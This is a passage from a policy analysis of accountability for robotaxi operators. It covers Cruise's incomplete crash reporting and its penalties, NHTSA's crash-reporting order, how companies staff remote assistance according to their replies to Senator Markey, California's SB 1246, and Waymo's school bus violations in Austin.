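In June 2025 NHTSA replaced the one-day deadline with the current five-day deadline, which applies to any crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian. The five days start when a company has *notice*, which NHTSA defines to include unverified allegations in a news story or a lawsuit, so a company can't postpone its report by investigating first. NHTSA also dropped the updates that were due at fixed times. A company must now update its report by the fifteenth of the following month if it receives materially new information.

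Under these rules Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October, and by then it could not have claimed that the facts were still coming in. Dropping fixed updates is less clearly an improvement. NHTSA expects only 4% of its five-day reports on driving systems to need updating, so a fixed schedule would produce many unnecessary reports. But Cruise corrected its account in a report that it had to file anyway. In the current order, NHTSA also asks companies to report errors as soon as possible, but a company that knew a fact from the start and considered it irrelevant might think it had no error to correct and nothing new to add.

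The order has not changed since. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, kept it in its current form for the 106 companies it covers. Some commenters had asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

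In July, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counted 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems in reports from the second half of 2025. The agency said its contacts with companies since the amendment had helped open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, though these figures may also include driver-assistance systems. NHTSA was still drafting a rule to make the order a permanent regulation. Without that rule or a renewal, the reporting duty ends in April 2028.

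The public can read the reports on NHTSA's website, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields, including the narrative, where Cruise should have described the dragging. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with redacted records of Tesla crashes.

### What it cost Cruise

The consequences arrived over 14 months and rested on quite different powers:

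| Date | Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | State rules on unsafe vehicles and on misrepresenting safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 driving systems | Federal law on vehicle safety defects |
| December 2023 | Cruise cuts nearly a quarter of its staff | Company decision |
| June 2024 | Cruise pays $112,500 in a CPUC settlement | Commission's charge of incomplete information and misleading public comments |
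| September 2024 | Cruise pays $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA | Civil penalties for incomplete reports under the Standing General Order |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | Federal charge of providing a false record to influence an investigation |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi service | Owner's business decision |

Cruise settled the criminal charge through a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company meets certain terms. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance programme and report annually to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing Quinn Emanuel's findings and for ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked there. By January 2024, the chief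 executive, Kyle Vogt, the chief product officer, the head of communications and nine others had left.

The three payments add up to about $2.1 million. Under the current penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, a company that left one incomplete report uncorrected for 31 days and another for 24, as Cruise did, would owe $1.53 million. That is close to what NHTSA collected, though the agency may have reached its figure another way. A company of GM's size can easily afford to leave a report incomplete for a month at that rate. The order now allows up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, so NHTSA could demand far more from the next company.

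The suspension hurt Cruise much more. It immediately ended the driverless service in San Francisco, and Cruise then halted its driving nationwide. The DMV could not issue a milder order then, though it has been able to since April 2026. It is less certain that the crash also caused the company's demise. GM attributed its withdrawal to the time and money a robotaxi business would need and to growing competition, and those problems would have existed without the crash.

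### Bad judgment or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise's disclosures are good evidence for this, since a company planning to conceal the dragging would hardly have made them. Cruise's NHTSA team chose the full video because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball", and it sent the agency a copy less than three hours after the meeting. Cruise also showed the dragging to the city's police, fire and transport officials.

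Other evidence is harder to explain as innocent confusion. The talking points for NHTSA included the claim that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response". Two people told the investigators that someone who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved afterwards that the regulators had not noticed the dragging. Their accounts are hearsay, but they are consistent with a team that had prepared an answer and kept quiet when the regulators did not ask.

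The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview any regulators. It also could not interview several contractors who had been at the scene, or two remote assistance workers who had apparently seen parts of the crash, whom it learned of only after the layoffs.

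Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The charge and the firm's conclusion can both be right, since the charge concerned a written report and the best evidence of good faith concerns the meetings and the video. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial, which reveals little about what any individual intended. But after the agreement, Quinn Emanuel's conclusion no longer settles the question of intent.

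Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, thinks Cruise's worst conduct was towards the public. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, he argues that the company misled people through the press and that at some point this became intentional. Cruise's head of communications had written that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith replies that Cruise had already shared something. Once its leaders knew their account was incomplete and chose not to correct it, the account became what Smith calls a lie by omission.

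This seems right regardless of whose internet connection failed. It also shows a gap in the penalties. Federal prosecutors and NHTSA acted over reports to a regulator, and the CPUC's complaint about public comments concerned Cruise's dealings with the commission. Nobody fined Cruise for the "complete stop" statement, though far more people read it than will read a federal crash report.

Smith also complains that Quinn Emanuel quotes Cruise's employees at length but reports none of GM's internal discussions. According to a footnote, Cruise largely operated independently of GM. But GM owned about 79% of the business and pressed Cruise to correct its federal report. A reader can't tell what GM knew in the first weeks of October or why it took a month to intervene. If a fleet operator is to be the accountable principal, its owner's part in a failure needs the same scrutiny, particularly when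 the owner can close the operator down.

Luu thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal for a technology company, and probably more open than at most such companies. If so, replacing a dozen people at Cruise would do little to stop the next operator from doing the same.

### The operator as witness

After an ordinary crash, the police can question the drivers. In this case, one driver had fled, the Cruise car had no driver, and the pedestrian was badly injured. The police could have impounded the Cruise car, but they let the company take it away in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A Cruise contractor photographed a trail of blood on the road, and those pictures went into the company's own database.

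Regulators needed Cruise because no outside agency would have analyzed the car's data as quickly as the company's engineers did. About six hours after the crash, the engineers worked out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and by noon they had charted its movements. The weakness was that regulators relied on the company's account of what its evidence showed. The DMV's director was due to visit Cruise that same day to discuss the company's request to expand its San Francisco fleet. The executive hosting the visit emailed the director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging, which gave the DMV a better impression of Cruise.

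Regulators learned more from the raw footage than from any of Cruise's summaries. NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon and raised the dragging with Cruise ten days later. The DMV had no copy, heard about the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask for the footage. Requiring operators to send the complete video with every serious crash report would have closed most of this gap. The volume would be manageable, since NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports on driving systems a year, or roughly eight a day. NHTSA's objection that verification causes delay would not apply, because the operator would only have to send the file. Britain has instead made it a crime to withhold certain safety information.

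Video can't show why the software pulled the car over, however. Finding that out requires logs and code that the developer controls. Exponent's analysis is public only in heavily redacted form, and according to Smith, even the number of cameras on the car is hidden. Regulators would need their own access to the logs, and people who can read them, to check such an analysis properly.

The missing information also affected who decided whether to stop the fleet. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That figure is some evidence that its cars seldom hit people, but it doesn't show what a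 car would do with a person already underneath, and the software could have made the same mistake again. The DMV might have weighed this differently, but on 3 October it didn't know there was a decision to make. The cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks.

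## How robotaxi companies staff remote assistance

In the Cruise crash, the car pulled forward before a remote worker could connect to it. In normal operation, too, remote staff usually wait for a car to contact them. But they influence what cars do next, and because they work for the fleet operator, the operator is more clearly responsible for their mistakes than for faults in software it bought from a supplier.

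Most of the public record on remote assistance dates from February 2026, when Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about it. Six, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, develop driverless cars or shuttles, and the seventh, Aurora, develops driverless trucks. The published replies begin with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, draws on all seven replies.

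### What happens when a car asks for help

If traffic cones block a robotaxi's lane and its software can't determine whether to go around them, the car slows or stops and sends a request for help, often with a proposed plan such as moving into the next lane. At Waymo, software passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent views the scene through the car's cameras and approves the plan or suggests another path. The driving system checks the answer against its current sensor data, then follows the advice, rejects it, or waits. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

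The average exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Markey, and the car usually resolves the issue itself before the agent answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the robotaxi developer Motional leaves its car in a minimal risk condition and may send someone to it. At Waymo, a senior group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, dealings with the police and towing.

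Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who must brake. In remote assistance, an agent may approve a path, but if a child then runs into it, the car must detect the child and stop by itself. A remote driver would have to spot the child on slightly delayed video and brake. The California DMV makes much the same distinction, and counts someone who does even part of the driving in real time as a remote driver.

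As a last resort, Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, provided the car is stationary or barely moving when they take control and the driving system grants access. Tesla says in its letter that this lets staff move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Waymo does not call this remote driving, but the human decides when the car moves and roughly where it goes. Waymo is therefore right only if the driving system can still stop for an obstacle, and it did not say explicitly that the system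 can do so while this tool is in use.

The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance also affects the duty to explain. If a remote driver hits a parked car, the parked car's owner can argue ordinary careless driving. But when a robotaxi hits the car after following a remote assistant's bad advice, the owner needs the logs to find out whether the assistant misread the scene, the robotaxi sent a misleading picture, or the software should have refused the advice.

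### Where the staff work and what they can do

Markey's staff combined the letters with later correspondence. Delays in this table are one-way and typical unless marked otherwise.

| Company | Where staff work | Driving licence | Delay | Can staff move the vehicle themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
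| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Local | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms in the Philippines | Only with the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | No |

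Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time. Roughly half of its agents work in two Philippine cities, and Waymo supervises them through vendors. Aurora and Tesla told Senator Markey that their remote staff are their own employees.

Employers are liable for their employees' torts but usually not for those of an independent contractor, so a person harmed by bad advice from an agent in the Philippines might face a dispute over who employed the agent. Waymo would have a hard time denying responsibility, since it sets the training, certifies agents for each type of request and withdraws certification after mistakes. A court could treat that much control as employment, or find that Waymo itself was careless in training or supervising the agent. Under California's testing regulations, the DMV can suspend or restrict a manufacturer's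 permit over an unreasonable risk, whether the manufacturer's employees or its contractors caused it.

Markey's office also objects to the delay, which is two-thirds longer for Waymo's agents in the Philippines than for those in its US centres. Distance explains much of the gap. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 56 milliseconds to cover the 11,200 km between San Francisco and Manila. However, Motional's agents in Las Vegas wait longer for a car's signal than Waymo's agents in the Philippines do, so a company's network can affect the delay more than distance does.

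In remote assistance, the human agent usually adds more delay than the network. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, a car moving at 30 mph travels 220 feet in that time. The extra round-trip network delay to the Philippines adds about 9 feet.

Markey's staff argue that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test of road rules. Waymo responds that it teaches its Philippine agents the local rules. Aurora requires a US licence, partly so that it can check an applicant's driving record. Motional exempts a few agents who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, which is sensible because an assistant needs to know the rules but doesn't need to work the pedals. A written test on each city's rules would therefore be better evidence than either kind of licence. The error rates of Waymo's American and Philippine agents on the same types of request would be better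 still. Waymo measures how often its agents answer correctly, but did not give Markey the results.

### Staffing ratios and what they leave out

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff intervene. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers. Waymo confirmed that it keeps detailed counts by city and time of day but called them confidential. Motional disclosed only that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. Motional didn't disclose the totals, so these percentages don't show whether remote interactions have become more or less frequent.

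Waymo did publish enough for a rough calculation. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week, alongside the 70 agents on duty. That gives:

- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents = about 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 340 miles per agent-hour

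The ratio of 43 cars per agent is weak evidence either that Waymo's staffing is thin or that its cars hardly need people, partly because the 3,000 vehicles include those that are charging or parked. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph when they drive, about 1,590 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

The figure of 340 miles per agent-hour measures how many agents Waymo has on duty for the miles its cars drive, not how often the cars use them. At that staffing level, the fleet would get one answer every 57 miles if each agent answered six requests an hour, and one every 6 miles if each answered 60. Even at 60 requests an hour, agents who spent 30 seconds on each would be idle half the time. The figure is also a weekly average, so it doesn't show peak demand, when many cars may request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

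In November 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistance agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The two staffing figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but they can both be right because the newspaper counted the wider operations staff, while Cruise counted only remote assistance agents.

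Cruise's figures are more informative than Waymo's because they include the time cars spent getting help. An agent covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift, while an agent covering 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time is busy for 80%.

### The companies' reasons for saying little

The companies' main defence is that the vehicle stays in control, so a human's mistake can't make it do something dangerous. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional writes that its system will not proceed if it detects an object in the way. This is good evidence about collisions, since a driving system that can detect a cyclist doesn't need a human's instruction to avoid hitting them.

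It is much weaker evidence about situations that the car's software cannot interpret reliably. The car requests help because of that uncertainty, so the software may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software's veto therefore protects people best against hazards the software can already recognise.

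Several companies say their cars will pull over or stop safely if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office treats this as an admission that the cars need human help. They do need it to finish some trips, but a car that can stop safely by itself does not need a human to avoid a crash. It remains unclear where the car will stop, and it could block a fire engine even if its passenger is safe.

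Another defence is that counting requests would mislead people. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argues that companies count differently, so their numbers can't be compared. Publishing a count might also discourage companies from designing cars to request help in uncertain situations, much as California's old disengagement reports made cautious test drivers look bad.

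These are good reasons not to rank companies by raw request counts, but Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which a human's input changed the car's driving plan. That share would leave out cabin checks and questions the car resolved by itself. Waymo called the raw number "not material" and gave no figure for the share. A regulator could address May Mobility's objection by defining a common measure, such as the number of answers per 1,000 miles that changed a car's path.

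The companies also cite trade secrets. Waymo fears that competitors could infer its engineering progress and growth plans from how often its vehicles request remote assistance. This is plausible, since a falling rate would show how quickly the software was improving. Cruise published a similar figure in 2023 without obvious harm, but it collapsed soon afterwards, so its experience is weak evidence that disclosure is safe.

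Confidentiality can justify keeping a number from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a regulator that can protect it. Aurora and Waymo offered Markey further discussion, and Aurora offered a briefing that would protect its proprietary information. Confidentiality is a less convincing reason to refuse Markey's request for a list of crashes and near-misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional answered that it had none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, although it and Zoox leave the narratives in their federal crash reports open to the public. Those reports would not reveal bad advice that did not lead to a crash.

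In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, visiting one site for several days, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice and did not amount to remote driving. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own assurances. But the best-practice standard came from a consortium of companies in the industry, and a finding that staff follow procedures doesn't show how often their answers are wrong.

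### What experiments find about delay and workload

Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as finding that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 13 feet at 30 mph but about 4 feet at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit for remote driving removes much of the danger. Tesla also says it checks the connection before accepting commands. However, it is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving, and it did not disclose its delay.

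Markey's staff acknowledge that no comparable threshold exists for remote assistance. An older experiment suggests why people can cope with longer delays there. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell had people operate a mechanical hand with delays of one to about three seconds. They began making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and then moving again. They took longer but could still do the task accurately. Remote assistance is similar in that the assistant gives one answer and then waits while the car acts on it. The car can deal with anything that changes during the wait.

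Workload may be the more serious problem. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles while handling other tasks. With 16, their performance and grasp of the situation fell significantly. The researchers proposed that people perform markedly worse when busy more than about 70% of the time. On Cruise's figures, its agents would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time, so some may have passed that point. The robotaxi companies could compute the same percentage for their staff, but none gave it to Markey.

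Another study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), modelled one person supervising several drones. Estimates of how many drones a person could handle fell by up to 67% when they included the time drones spent waiting for attention. Most of the loss came from operators losing track of what was going on. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, estimated capacity fell by 36%.

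These results do not give a safe number of robotaxis per agent, because the participants were responsible for the same group of vehicles throughout, while a Waymo agent helps one car at a time and has no responsibility for it afterward. But the agent also hasn't seen what led up to each scene and needs time to understand it, so pressing agents for speed is risky. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and how it weighs the two probably matters more than whether each agent has 43 cars or 30.

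Shift lengths also differ widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Every company except Motional described some way of managing fatigue, but none gave Markey evidence of how its agents' accuracy changes over a shift.

### Rules for remote staff

California's 2026 testing regulations set far stricter conditions for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a DMV permit and must have held a licence for three years, with no drink- or drug-driving convictions in the past ten years and no at-fault injury crashes on record. The company must also explain when remote driving may occur and how it will limit fatigue. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and training for each type of request. The assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop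 and immobilise it, and must obey police officers during a traffic stop.

Companies must explain to the DMV how they decide how many assistants to have on duty. For a driverless service, the safety case must also state the average and maximum delay between cars and staff, and describe the tests showing that the service can handle those delays. If Aurora or Tesla seeks a driverless permit in California, it will therefore have to give the DMV figures that it declined to give a senator. The rules don't set a maximum delay or a minimum number of staff.

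The California DMV told the State Assembly that it accepts licences from other countries, so remote staff do not need an American licence and can work abroad. The Assembly also found that, among remote drivers, only those driving heavy trucks have a legal limit on their hours, which is 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. Taxi drivers in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, but this rule does not apply to people who drive robotaxis remotely.

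Senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 has since tightened some of these rules in California. It became law by early October 2026 and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The company has to pay these penalties, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

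Legislators disagreed about which remote staff the bill should cover. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that an early version treated remote drivers and assistants alike and required both to hold a California licence. The bill still covered both groups in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026). The version sent to the governor required only remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a US licence, according to the summary in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. If the law matches that summary, Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines, and none of Markey's seven companies would have to relocate staff, because only Tesla permits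 remote driving and its staff already meet the requirement.

A bill in the District of Columbia would regulate staffing more directly. Its November 2026 version would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a licence, and set a ratio of operators to vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A ratio is easy to check, but like Waymo's figure of 43, it counts a car that requests help once a day the same as one that requests it every few miles. A limit on how long cars wait for a response would be harder to audit but closer to what other road users care about.

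At the federal level, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's practices (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which its supporters say would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). Markey has promised legislation that would deal with remote staff more broadly, setting standards for where they work, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to the vehicle, along with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Those requirements could reveal how often the cars send requests for help, if they cover the staff responses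 that changed what a car did.

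## Waymo and the Austin school buses: a human error inside the fleet

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer that changed what the car did. The details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

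At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. An empty Waymo Jaguar coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Jaguar sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this one on the Jaguar's side of the road. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Jaguar drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Jaguar did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

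The Waymo behaved better than the human drivers around it until the answer arrived. It is not known what it would have done without an answer.

Much of the criticism of Waymo's remote staff concerns those in the Philippines, but this mistake came from one of its American centres. The question was about what the camera showed, so a test on Texas road rules would probably not have prevented the error. One mistake isn't enough to tell whether American or Philippine agents make more of them. It also has no bearing on Senator Markey's security concern, reported in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre.

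The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or published a final report. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected it to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would mean 2027 at the earliest. The preliminary account leaves out what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, and whether they could have replied "can't tell".

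### Violations before and after the fix

By January, Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the software across its fleet |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop during school travel hours |
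| 1 December | A Waymo passes another bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 19 December | A Waymo passes a bus as a child prepares to cross the street |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymos pass two more buses, one of them on a special-needs route |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped, then driven around the front of a school bus near students who were getting off (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Waymo first told Reuters, in a statement The Autopian quoted, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

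Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gave a different cause. The driving system has features that keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

This fault can't account for all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine since May 2025, and any before the August release must have had another cause. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman notes that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't match a fault that makes a stopped car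 start again too soon.

The district's demand appears in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter in which its lawyers complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo had only begun to install the main update that day and took until 17 November to finish, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. These five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early rather than that the update failed. The violations from December onwards are better evidence that it failed. The district told Reuters that the one on 1 December showed the changes had not resolved the problem, according to the copy of the report kept by the AI Incident Database.

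The letter put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more in about five weeks of classes, or one a week. Chance alone could explain a drop that small.

NHTSA has since found that most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but Austin knew of 16 violations by 18 November. If NHTSA's total includes those, it must also include at least 17 later ones, far more than the district had reported by mid-January. Some may be less serious, because NHTSA's definition includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load.

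Waymo answered the recall query by saying it had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That can be true even if most incidents followed the update, because they could have occurred between November and March. If true, it is also good news for Austin, where *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that all 519 school buses have carried cameras since 2024. The city had roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November, and at January's rate Waymo would have received about 20 citations in that time. A lack of citations is much weaker evidence of improvement in cities where buses have no cameras.

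### Waymo's record and Koopman's criticism

The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, believing that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). It also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians overall than human drivers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)).

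Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey-based figure from school transport officials that Education Week cites. But Koopman argues that Waymo is worse. He divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its roughly 200 vehicles there and gets 12%, compared with about 1% for the city's human-driven cars.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive much further than private cars. On the company's figures of 3,000 vehicles and four million miles a week, each robotaxi covers about 1,300 miles a week. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from twelvefold to about twofold. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, since a robotaxi working at midnight adds miles but meets no school buses. In *Information Request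 ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters each car had. Waymo's recall report mentions that its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but gives no rates for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

Koopman's main objection, which doesn't depend on the rate, is that a good average is no excuse for a known failure in a specific situation. He thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each situation. A careful driver stops for a school bus every time. The counter-argument is that robotaxis may still save lives overall. If Waymo left Austin's streets for eight hours a day, some of its passengers would ride with human drivers, who by Waymo's figures injure more pedestrians.

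That would be a serious reason to refuse if a daily shutdown were the only option, but Koopman lists several less disruptive ones. Waymo could have treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading, put safety drivers in the cars at school times, or routed the cars away from bus stops, whose locations and times school districts publish. In effect, it would have taken loading school buses out of its operational design domain until it had a working fix. As far as Koopman knows, Waymo did none of this. Its overall record is a good reason to keep its cars on the road, but not to send them past bus stops at 7:55 a.m. with a known fault.

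The district could not force Waymo to stop operating during school hours. NHTSA asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), but did not order it to. The tickets cost $300 each, so 24 would total $7,200.

### Who answers for the "No"

The obvious person to hold accountable is the agent in Novi, who looked at a bus with flashing lights and gave the wrong answer. It isn't publicly known who employed the agent. In its account of a different incident, the NTSB refers to "a Waymo remote assistance agent" in Novi, but that could describe a vendor's employee or Waymo's own. If the Jaguar had hit a child, the family's lawyers would have wanted to know who the employer was, because Waymo could more easily disclaim a contractor's mistake than an employee's.

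The driving system also accepted the answer. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose cars send this question 1,000 times, always when their software is 90% sure that the bus is loading, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time:

- In 900 cases the bus is loading, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them.
- In 100 cases the bus is not loading, and agents correctly answer "No" in 98 of them.

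Agents therefore answer "No" 116 times, and 18 of those answers (16%) are wrong. A car that drives on after every "No" will pass a bus illegally about one in six of those times, even though its agents are right 98% of the time. If the car needed the same answer from a second agent, the share would fall below half a percent, provided the two agents made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes might not be independent if both saw the same poor image. The car could also wait for the bus to move. Waymo decides which of these rules its software follows.

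Waymo also designed the question, which combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the agent took it for another kind of bus or missed the lights. An agent who had just watched four cars drive past might also have assumed that the lights were off. NHTSA had seen the risk almost six weeks before the incident, when it asked Waymo in its information request what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and how the company designs the screen its agents use.

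The best argument for holding the fleet operator accountable is that mistakes by individual agents are a predictable result of running a fleet. One agent may go months without making such a mistake, but a company whose agents answer thousands of questions can be sure that some answers will be wrong. It can measure how many are wrong and decide how its cars use the answers.

Waymo would also struggle to shift responsibility to the agent without contradicting itself, because it maintains that its agents only give advice and that the car does the driving. If that is right, Waymo's driving system decided to pass the bus. If the agent decided, a human working for Waymo took part in the driving. Waymo is the accountable principal in either case.

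### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the worker anyway. Two days after the NTSB published its preliminary account, a trade magazine ran the headline "NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing", although the NTSB had not determined that (School Bus Fleet).

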